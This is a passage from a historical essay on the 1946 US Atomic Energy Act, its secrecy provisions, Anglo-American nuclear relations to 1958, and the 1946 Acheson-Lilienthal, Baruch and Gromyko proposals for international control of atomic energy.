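| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy; the July draft also reserved four seats on the commission | No exemption from the rules against holding civilian office | Exempt for one post, Director of Military Application, which only a member of the armed forces can hold |
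| Fissile material | Commission has broad powers to acquire property and regulate | Government owns all of it | Commission owns all of it |
| Patents | Commission can keep patents secret or block them (July draft) | None on fissile material; compulsory licences for devices (Truman's terms) | None on making fissile material or on weapons; compulsory licences where the public interest requires |
| Weapons | An advisory board on military applications (July draft) | Civilian custody | Commission makes and holds them; president approves production each year and can order delivery to the forces |
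| Penalties for disclosing secrets | Up to ten years and $10,000 | Milder at first; Congress added the heavy penalties later | Up to ten years and $10,000, or twenty years and $20,000 for deliberate betrayal; death or life imprisonment in the worst cases |

The row on penalties is evidence against the usual view that the scientists won. The prospect of ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine had alarmed them in October. The final Act made this the maximum for the lesser offence of passing on secret data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country. Someone who acted with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. Wellerstein's entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in The President and the Bomb, attributes the harsh punishments to last-minute changes that thwarted some of the scientists' goals.

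### How the Act worked

The AEC had a monopoly on fissile material. A miner on private land could own the uranium ore he dug up, but needed a licence from the AEC to sell more than a trivial amount. On public land, the government reserved the uranium for itself. Once somebody enriched the uranium, or a reactor turned part of it into plutonium, the AEC owned the product, wherever in the country it was. A university or hospital could receive some of this material for research or treatment but could never own it, and the AEC could not give any one applicant enough for a bomb.

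Likewise, only the AEC could own plants for making fissile material, except research plants too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private companies could still run the AEC's plants under contract, as they had for the Manhattan Project.

One clause largely ruled out a private nuclear power industry. The AEC could license commercial uses of atomic energy after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait while Congress was in session. But apart from small-scale research, it could not license any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. Power reactors produce plutonium, so a private company could not legally have run one. Congress changed this in 1954.

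The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, and he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. All the first terms ended two years after the Act became law, and later members served staggered five-year terms. The president decided each year how much fissile material the AEC should make, and work on weapons could go ahead only with his consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year.

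A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, each paid $50 a day, advised on science and had to meet at least four times a year. It closely resembled the board of eminent part-timers that Groves had wanted, but it had no power to make decisions. Oppenheimer became its first chairman, and its first members included Conant and Fermi. All three had accepted or defended the May-Johnson bill, and they were soon advising the commission created in its place.

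Congress also kept close control through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from the same party in each group. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. It could summon witnesses and hire its own experts. Because most members of Congress had no access to the facts, the committee's eighteen members would have great influence over what the rest could decide.

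Congress expected the Act to change. Section 1 states that the civilian uses of atomic energy cannot be foreseen and that any law would need revision from time to time. Under section 8, a later treaty or international agreement approved by Congress would override any conflicting part of the Act. Congress was leaving room for an international authority that might soon take over much of the AEC's work.

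### Soldiers against civilians

Accounts of this year usually describe a contest over whether the army would keep control of atomic energy, which the civilians won. Atomic Archive tells it roughly that way, as McMahon did at the time. This is partly right, since Groves did want more officers and military custody of the weapons, and Royall tried to reserve seats for the armed services.

Both the May-Johnson and McMahon bills put the programme under a commission, and even Royall's July draft, the most military version, had five civilians and four officers on it. Bush and Conant, both civilians, had supplied the basis for that draft. They thought it gave officers too large a role, but they still went to Congress to support the resulting bill, perhaps because they preferred a flawed law soon to waiting for a good one. The scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not share that reason to hurry,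 and they were at least as angry about prison terms and control of research as about military involvement.

The two sides differed more clearly over who would run the programme day to day. May-Johnson allowed a military officer to serve as administrator but did not require it, so a president who appointed a civilian might have ended up with something much like the AEC. In that respect, the 1946 Act mainly limited later presidents' choices.

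The Act requires members of the General Advisory Committee to come from civilian life, but contains no such rule for the five commissioners. An 1870 law barring serving army officers from civil office kept them off the commission. Congress suspended that law only for the Director of Military Application.

Civilian control under the Act covered only who made and held nuclear weapons. Wellerstein points out that the Act contains nothing about their use, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch them. The president could also order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary, so civilian custody would last as long as presidents wanted it to.

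### Britain, France and the Soviet Union

Three other governments set up bodies for the same technology in the same period.

| Country | Body | Start | Who ran it | Who they answered to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Special Committee and First Chief Directorate | 20 August 1945 | Lavrenti Beria; Boris Vannikov | Stalin |
| France | Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) | 18 October 1945 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie; Raoul Dautry | Head of the government |
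| Britain | Branch of the Ministry of Supply | October 1945 | John Cockcroft for research; Lord Portal for production | Minister of supply and a secret cabinet committee |
| United States | AEC | 1 August 1946 | Five commissioners | President and Joint Committee |

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge of the Soviet bomb project. Vannikov, the munitions minister, ran the directorate that managed the work. Beria could draw on prison labour, and no legislature or newspaper had any say. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science and sat on the Special Committee. Pyotr Kapitsa also sat on the committee, but he quarrelled with Beria and left within months.

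De Gaulle's provisional government created the CEA by ordinance and gave it unusual freedom from the ordinary ministries. An administrator shared the leadership with a scientist, Joliot-Curie, who was by then an open member of the Communist Party and would certainly have failed an American security check. The CEA's remit included national defence, but France had no bomb programme yet, and the early work was on research and power.

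Britain put atomic energy under an existing ministry, the Ministry of Supply, which bought weapons for the armed forces. In October 1945 the government announced a research establishment at Harwell, which Cockcroft would direct. Early in 1946 it put Portal, who had led the Royal Air Force through the war, in charge of making fissile material. The Americans were arguing at the time about whether a military man could hold a similar job, but Portal's appointment caused far less controversy. Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act in November 1946. It allowed the minister to license private activity and acquire what he needed but, unlike the American law, did not make all fissile material government property.

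The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all put nuclear material under state control, and none of them left the programme with the army. This is some evidence that the technology pushed governments in the same direction, but it is limited because Soviet industry already belonged to the state, and Britain and France were nationalising coal and electricity in the same years for unrelated reasons. The American case is the strongest evidence, because a Congress that favoured private enterprise created a public monopoly. However, the government had built and paid for the plants during the war, so Congress was keeping an industry it already owned rather than taking one from private owners.

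A government can control fissile material by owning it, or by licensing it with powers of seizure, as British law provided. The physics made some such control necessary, but it did not determine whether a minister, a commission, a scientist or a police chief should be in charge, or whether a legislature should be able to question them. Governments mostly settled these questions by relying on institutions they already had. The term "civilian" does not describe the results well, since it could apply even to Beria, who held a marshal's rank but ran the police rather than the army.

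The United States had the only working bomb plants but took almost a year to give them a permanent owner, while the Soviet Union, which had none, set up its committee in two weeks. Stalin, de Gaulle and the British cabinet could act by decree or under powers they already held. The United States was the only one of the four countries where a legislature debated the form of the new body before it was created.

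## Atomic secrecy becomes law, 1945 to 1958

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the AEC in charge of information as well as materials. Wartime secrecy had rested on army regulations, pledges that people on the project signed, and the Espionage Act of 1917. None of these clearly covered a private citizen who worked something out alone. The new law created a category of information that is secret by definition, whoever produces it. A year earlier, the army had published a book about how it made the bomb.

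### The Smyth Report

The War Department released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it. Anyone could buy it, and the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions a copy that cost 35 cents.

Bush and Conant wanted a report because they thought the public could not decide about atomic energy without some basic facts. Groves had a different reason, according to a participant in the discussions whose account JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduced. He expected great excitement and reckless talk from scientists once the bomb was public. Since nobody could control what they said, he thought a careful official statement was the lesser evil, because it could leave out anything vital and draw attention away from their statements.

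*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog, compares the opening statements by Smyth and Groves in the Smyth Report. Smyth wrote that citizens needed to be informed, and that engineers and scientists could explain the bomb to them. Groves wrote that the report contained everything the government could safely release, and warned readers not to ask for more. Project scientists could now discuss anything in the report, but risked prosecution if they went beyond it. The Federation of American Scientists' review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* quotes his remark that "disclosure could be a form of control as well".

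The report named the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained fission and the chain reaction. It left out much of what a rival would have found hardest. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, notes that it barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium, was deliberately vague about critical mass, and described only the "obvious method" of firing one piece of fissile material into another. It did not mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, argues that these gaps did not make the report deceptive, because Groves had announced in it that he was withholding information.

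A Russian translation of the Smyth Report appeared early in 1946. The leaders of the Soviet project probably learned little from it, since Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the implosion bomb. But Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, could show the published report to his engineers, most of whom were not allowed to see spy reports. It also confirmed which ways of making fissile material had worked, which may have spared the Soviet programme some false starts. It is hard to judge how much time the report saved, because the project's leaders also had the spy reports.

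### The idea of an atomic secret

Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, writes that in 1945 people commonly believed there was a "secret of the bomb" that the government could lock in a vault away from its enemies. His history of atomic secrecy is an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The Federation of Atomic Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, it said, so secrecy would slow them only slightly and would harm American science. The argument was weaker for engineering, which a rival would still need years to learn. The Smyth Report published the physics but left out most of the industrial detail, which may have encouraged the popular belief that the bomb was mainly an idea that a spy could memorize.

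### From dissemination to control

In his bill of December 1945, McMahon tried to divide atomic information into two categories. "Basic scientific" information would circulate freely, while the commission could restrict "related technical" information under the Espionage Act. The bill classed results as basic and the techniques for achieving them as technical. This distinction works for some cases. The fact that a porous barrier can separate isotopes would be basic, and the method of making the barrier would be technical. The distinction works badly for critical mass, which is a fact of nature and also one of the numbers a bomb designer most needs.

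Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop even a former government employee from passing on military information in conversation or a private letter, unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He said the act also did not cover information of military value that private persons discovered for themselves.

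In April 1946, with the Canadian spy case in the news, the committee dropped both the distinction and the declaration supporting free dissemination. It replaced them with Restricted Data and made the whole Act subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, another review of Wellerstein's book, suggests that the new category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked the spy story while the committee was at work. The scandal probably explains why the senators went so far, but Patterson's gaps and the unworkable distinction would have needed some repair anyway.

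Conservatives in the House wanted stricter controls and called the bill a liberal plot to hand the secret to the Soviet Union. They proposed a ban on declassifying any military information, a requirement that all five commissioners approve each release, and five more years of army control. Most of these amendments failed, often narrowly, and a motion to send the bill back to committee fell short by nine votes.

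### Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using fissile material to generate power. The only exception is data that the AEC decides it can publish without harming the common defence and security.

Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that information within the Act's definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates. Officials do not have to classify it, and have the power only to release it. An ordinary military document, by contrast, is secret only if an official decides that its release would do harm and classifies it. People later called the Act's rule "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the Act and, according to Hewlett, the AEC's own staff almost never used them.

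In 1946 the secrecy rule mostly matched existing practice. The AEC inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all of them secret, and each needed review before release. The public received no substantial amount for more than a year. In August 1948 the AEC lifted secrecy from research in mathematics, instruments and most of the physical and biological sciences, but kept uranium, plutonium and reactor development secret. Quist quotes two writers who compared the Act to a tribe walling up an image of its war god for fear that somebody will steal or copy it.

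### A physicist with no government contract

Suppose that in 1947 a university physicist who has never worked for the government uses papers published before the war to calculate how much U-235 a bomb needs. She then realises that compressing the metal would reduce that amount. The text of the Act applies to her as follows.

1. Her results are Restricted Data. The definition covers "all data" about making weapons, with no exception for private work, and the AEC has not released these results.
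2. She has committed no crime by doing the calculation. The Act punishes people for acquiring Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
3. She probably has to report the squeezing method. Anyone who makes an "invention or discovery" useful for an atomic weapon must send the AEC a complete description within 60 days, unless a patent application already describes it. She cannot obtain a patent on a purely military method, but she can ask the AEC for an award.
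4. Whether she may tell anyone depends on what she expects to happen. Even without any wish to do harm, she commits the lesser offence under the Act if she has "reason to believe" that the data will help a foreign nation. A talk with a colleague down the corridor would probably be safe. An article in a journal that Soviet physicists read would be much riskier.
5. She does not need a security clearance to keep her notes. The Act requires FBI investigations for the AEC's employees, contractors and licensees, and she is none of these.

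She may therefore have to send the government a secret that it has no clear power to take from her. In July 1947 the attorney general, Tom Clark, told the AEC there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He admitted this reading was difficult to apply, and suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove any doubt. The AEC passed his letter to the Joint Committee, which took no action.

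A 1980 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, argues that the 1946 Act gave the AEC no authority over data held by people unconnected with the government. The lack of any clearance rule for them supports this view. But Clark's reading fits the definition better, and also the history, since Patterson had complained to the committee about this kind of discovery. Congress most likely meant the secrecy to reach private discoveries but did not think through how the AEC would enforce it.

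### The Pennsylvania physicists

A similar case had already begun in the autumn of 1945, when nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, five on the faculty and four graduate students, held seminars on the bomb. They had worked on radar during the war and had no access to atomic secrets. Using the Smyth Report and prewar papers, they worked out a good deal that the report had omitted, including the idea of setting off a bomb by "a spherically symmetrical implosion". Early in 1946 they sent a book to the publisher McGraw-Hill to show that secrecy was futile.

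The publisher's reviewers warned that parts of the book might be secret, and the authors agreed to show it to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, advised the department to say only that the book did not involve the project's own work, because marking particular passages would tell the authors which of their guesses were right. Groves nevertheless insisted on removing the section on bomb design. His declassification officer explained that the department preferred potential enemies to work out implosion for themselves.

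The authors gave in, but the AEC, which took over in January 1947, was unaware of the agreement and considered the old draft. It then wanted to recover the 30 or 40 copies the authors had sent out. The publisher had lost the list of recipients, so an FBI agent asked William Stephens, who had led the seminars, to write it out from memory. The book appeared late in 1948, already out of date, and attracted almost no attention. One of the former students had to answer for his part in it at a security hearing that year.

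Wellerstein points out that the authors had submitted the book voluntarily and might have escaped punishment if they had published it without doing so. Groves's cut did not keep the idea of implosion from the Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's description, but it may have kept it from other countries. The AEC declassified the idea only in 1951, for the trial of the accused spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

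The AEC still had no settled policy on such cases. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. No court ruled on the AEC's powers in either case, and the government first sued a publisher under the Act in 1979, in the *Progressive* case.

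### What secrecy protected and what it hid

The military had a serious argument for strict secrecy. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, written before Congress passed the Act and later published by the State Department, warned that any country able to use atomic energy in industry would be close to being able to build a bomb. It therefore treated industrial information as equivalent to the "know-how" of the weapon. It also argued that no realistic system of inspection could prevent secret production. If it was right about inspection, secrecy was one of the few remaining ways to slow other countries down, and even a delay of a year or two was worthwhile.

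Secrecy also kept American war planners from getting reliable figures for the atomic stockpile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes the first joint plan for war with the Soviet Union, from 1946, under which bombers would drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 cities if the Soviet Union attacked an American ally. The planners wrongly assumed that a large number of bombs would be ready at once. The magazine puts the stockpile at nine. The figure of seven often cited with the plan seems to come from a later report, in April 1947, when the AEC told Truman about a stockpile that probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

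Nine bombs would not have been enough for half the cities on the list even if every bomber had got through, and the planners expected to lose up to 35 per cent of them. The mistake did no damage because there was no war. But the officers were already treating atomic bombing as the main American answer to a Soviet attack, and they could not check whether it was possible.

Congress was in a similar position. In a speech in January 1949, McMahon, who had belonged to the Joint Committee from the start and had just become its chairman, said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. He called this secrecy unprecedented in peacetime, but had not decided whether the government should publish the number. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of the speech.

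### The break with Britain, 1943 to 1958

British scientists had joined the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. The Hyde Park note of 1944, which like the Quebec Agreement never went to the Senate, added that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

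In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". The British took this to include help with building their own plants. In April 1946 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had never meant to promise that. The United States had therefore begun to cut off cooperation before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August.

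The Act made it much harder for the United States to resume atomic cooperation with Britain. It barred exchanges on industrial uses with any nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its criminal clauses on weapons applied to anyone who helped "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have said this out of politeness, but Truman's officials did know of the agreement and had not shown it to the senators. Keeping the agreement secret had therefore helped to produce the law that broke it.

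In January 1947 Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain had started planning its own plutonium production before the Act existed, and its leaders wanted a bomb partly for the influence it would bring, so the Act does not fully explain the decision, though it is often given as the reason. The cut-off did strengthen their case, and it forced British engineers to repeat work that their colleagues had seen or done in America.

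Cooperation returned in stages, usually when the Americans wanted something:

- **January 1948.** Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and let the Americans have more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In return it got information on several subjects, none of them weapons.
- **1950.** Fuchs confessed to spying, which ended talks on a closer partnership.
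- **1951.** Congress allowed some exchanges on reactors and the production of fissile material. According to Quist, the president first had to obtain a written recommendation from the National Security Council and find that the exchange would not endanger American security.
- **1954.** The new Atomic Energy Act let allies learn a little about the effects and military use of weapons, but not how to design them.

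Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a month before the hydrogen bomb test, and President Eisenhower wanted to pool scientific work with allies. In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Britain was the only ally that met this condition, because it had spent the previous eleven years building the bomb without American help. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

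## The plans for international control, November 1945 to December 1946

In early November 1945 the British and Canadian prime ministers were about to arrive in Washington to discuss the bomb, and the American government still had no agreed position on international control. Byrnes asked Bush for help, and Bush wrote a plan within days. It developed the ideas that he and Conant had given Stimson a year earlier, but divided them into steps so that the United States could see how the Soviet Union behaved at one step before risking the next.

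Under Bush's plan, the United Nations would first set up an organisation to spread scientific information, including the basic science of fission. It would then create an inspectorate, which would gradually gain the right to visit any laboratory or plant in any country. Once inspection worked, every country would commit its fissile material to peaceful uses. Bush expected this to take years, and suggested that in the meantime the United States could go on making fissile material without assembling it into bombs.

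On 15 November Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a declaration that followed Bush's approach, though it did not include his suggestion about bombs. They proposed a UN commission with four tasks, which Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, later quoted from its terms of reference:

- extending the exchange of basic scientific information
- controlling atomic energy so that countries used it only for peaceful purposes
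- eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- protecting states that kept the rules, by inspection and other means, against those that broke them

The work would proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The three leaders also admitted that safeguards alone could not stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

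At a meeting in Moscow that ended on 27 December, Byrnes, the British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin and the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov agreed to propose the commission together. Molotov accepted most of the Western text, but wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, rather than to the General Assembly. Byrnes conceded this on matters of security. The General Assembly created the UNAEC on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The commission consisted of the eleven Security Council members and Canada, and could only make recommendations.

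### The case against relying on inspection

The American delegate to the UNAEC would need a plan. On 7 January Byrnes had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, whose other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. The others were Chester Barnard, president of a telephone company; Charles Thomas, a vice president of Monsanto; Harry Winne, a vice president of General Electric; and Oppenheimer, the only physicist.

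In the introduction to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had expected to present several alternatives and recommend none, but had agreed on a single plan after a month of study. They finished the report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on 16 March, and the State Department published it twelve days later as a basis for discussion rather than as official policy.

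The consultants began with the plan most people had in mind, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept their word. The difficulty was that a government could legally run a reactor under such a treaty, and inspectors would have to make sure that none of its plutonium went missing.

The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that able people would want a job policing and auditing, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would soon fall behind the people it was watching, and could not look for a factory that worked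 on a principle unknown to its staff.

The consultants put most weight on rivalry between countries. As long as governments competed for uranium and ran their own plants, they would suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat. Inspectors could not remove that motive. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

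### Dangerous and safe activities

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that only an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, be allowed to carry out the activities that lead to a bomb. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be in violation, whatever they meant to do with the ore. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions, and they could find an illegal plant more easily than they could catch a legal one breaking the rules.

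This could work only if the list of forbidden activities was fairly short, and the consultants thought the physics made it so. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot, but a reactor containing uranium can turn it into bomb material, so the Authority would need to control both. The consultants thought people might never reproduce the hydrogen fusion that powers the sun. The United States tested a hydrogen device less than seven years later, but a hydrogen bomb still needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a state without fissile material cannot make one.

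They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making a weapon from that. A plant also counted if somebody could adapt it for one of these purposes with small changes. That gave four kinds of dangerous activity:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
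- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Countries and private companies could do nearly everything else, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research without restriction. They could also run small research reactors and, later, power stations of up to a million kilowatts, on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants admitted that the power stations were a marginal case. They thought a government that diverted the fuel from one of them might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

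The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the boundary between safe and dangerous atomic activities would move as scientists learned more, and proposed that the Atomic Development Authority keep reviewing that boundary. For this reason the Authority, which would be responsible for preventing new bombs, would also do research on atomic explosives. No other body would be allowed to do this research.

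### What the Authority would own

The Authority would own all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, or control them under leases. It would also own the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants, the plutonium reactors and all the fissile material they produced. Countries and companies could only lease the material. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress was debating at the time, would give the AEC much the same position inside the United States, except that the AEC would not own the ore in private ground.

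The Authority would do most of its inspection in the course of this other work. Geologists surveying for uranium would notice secret mines, and engineers advising a licensed power station would see how it used its fuel. The consultants expected large-scale inspection only for raw materials. They suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government concerned to let the Authority's staff in.

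The plan also had to allow for a government seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants thought UN guards could be no more than a token force against the host country's army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in its chapter on organisation, instead proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain an advantage by seizing those on its territory. The Authority's charter would fix this distribution, putting security before economics. A host country could choose where on its territory a plant stood and would receive the electricity it produced.

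A country that seized the plants on its soil would give other governments an obvious warning, and the consultants estimated that it would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Other governments could use that time to take over the plants on their own soil. If the plan broke down in this way, the countries would begin an arms race from an even start.

The consultants did not fully work out one drawback of the plan. The Soviet Union had no working bomb plants in 1946 and would have needed several years to build its own. With an Authority plant on its territory, it could have had bombs about a year after deciding to seize it. The plan would have replaced a delay of several years, which would have ended anyway, with a delay of about a year that began with a public warning. The consultants also did not say how many countries would have plants, or what would count as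 a balance if most of the hosts were American allies.

### Denaturing

The plan for licensed power stations depended on denaturing. The Authority would mix another isotope of the same element into the fissile material before leasing it out. The mixture would still work in a reactor, but nobody could easily make a bomb from it. A government could not remove the denaturant by ordinary chemistry because isotopes of the same element are chemically almost identical, which is also why enrichment is hard.

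The details of denaturing were secret, and some readers thought it could completely prevent bombs from being made. Groves called together twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to correct this. Their statement appears in a Department of State release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), dated 9 April. They wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant to remove the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had such a plant. They added that denaturing some materials would make a bomb much weaker but not prevent it.

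For U-235, the denaturant is U-238. Suppose that the Authority leases out uranium that is 20 per cent U-235. Somebody who wants to enrich it to 90 per cent has to raise the ratio of U-235 to U-238 from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase. With the porous barriers used at Oak Ridge, which improve the ratio by a factor of 1.0043 at best,

$$1.0043^{835} \approx 36,$$

so the gas has to pass through about 835 stages, half as many as when starting from natural uranium. The stages can also be much smaller. A kilogram of U-235 comes in five kilograms of the leased uranium, but in at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium. By enriching the fuel to 20 per cent, the Authority would already have done most of the work. The U-238 causes another problem, because some of it turns into plutonium while the reactor runs.

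Denaturing works even less well for plutonium. The denaturant is plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting and gives off neutrons spontaneously. In 1944 Los Alamos had to give up a plutonium bomb of the Hiroshima type because these neutrons would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces came fully together. The Nagasaki design avoided this by squeezing the plutonium very fast. Adding more plutonium-240 makes an early start likely in that design too, but the bomb still explodes, and even at its weakest would probably equal several hundred tons of ordinary explosive. Plutonium-240 also does not dilute the material as U-238 dilutes U-235, because the fast neutrons in a bomb can split it.

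In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, and it disclosed the test in 1977. It has not published the plutonium's exact composition, and the term then covered purer material than it usually does now, so the test does not prove that every mixture from a power reactor would work in a bomb. There is still a physical reason to doubt that denaturing would work, because a bomb can be made without removing the plutonium-240.

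Most power stations today use something like denatured uranium, fuel that is less than 5 per cent U-235 and cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. But the consultants' plan required denatured fuel to be safe enough for countries and companies to use under licence. They had estimated that for every kilowatt from a licensed power station, the Authority would have to generate about another kilowatt in the reactors that made the station's fuel, so countries and companies could produce about half of the world's nuclear electricity. If denatured fuel was not safe, power stations belonged on the dangerous list, and the Authority would have to run nearly all of them.

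### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to represent the United States on the UNAEC. Baruch presented the American plan at the commission's opening session on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the spreading of plants around the world. He was less definite about who would own the ore. He wanted the Authority to have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, on terms that varied with the type of deposit. He also said the public had overestimated denaturing.

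Baruch's main additions concerned punishment. The consultants had relied on early warning and left other countries to decide how to respond. He wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences: illegally having or using a bomb, illegally having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence.

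Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members could stop the Security Council from punishing anyone. Baruch therefore proposed that no country should have a veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants' longer estimate, a year or more, was for building an arsenal rather than a first bomb. Baruch conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

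Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. He did not say how long this would take or who would decide that the system was working. He also said that a country giving up its "winning weapons" needed a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself. He did not say whether the United States would keep its bombs until it had that guarantee.

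### The Gromyko proposal

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a plan that began with eliminating atomic weapons. In *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, Gromyko (1946) asked countries to promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy their stocks within three months. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported in *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* that the three months ran from signature. In the draft, they ran from the convention's entry into force, which required Security Council approval and ratification by half the signatories, including all five permanent members.

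Each country would also have six months to pass laws setting severe penalties for violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, and countries outside the United Nations could sign too. A second Soviet proposal would organise the UNAEC's work under two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on preventing the harmful use of atomic energy. The second committee would work out methods of control, but the ban could take effect before it finished.

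The proposed convention did not provide for inspectors. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled a week later that the proposal obscured the basic issue, which he took to be inspection. He suggested replying with an offer to discuss the control of all weapons (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

Some delegates thought that Gromyko was leaving punishment entirely to each government. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that on 31 July he called this a misinterpretation, because the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet Union could still veto sanctions against itself. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

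| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko proposal, 19 June 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases ore deposits, and owns dangerous plants and all fissile material | Authority manages dangerous plants, owns what they make, and has "dominion" over ore | Governments keep their plants and materials |
| Inspection | Mostly a search for secret mining; otherwise part of running and licensing plants | Much the same, with assured entry for the Authority's staff | None in the convention |
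| Punishment | No fixed penalties; violations serve as a warning to other countries | Penalties for five offences, fixed in advance | National criminal law; Security Council sanctions possible |
| Veto | Not discussed | None for states that break the atomic agreement | Unchanged |
| Order of steps | Raw materials, then production plants, then explosives; dates left to negotiation | Control comes into effect in stages fixed by the charter | Ban first, with methods of control to follow |
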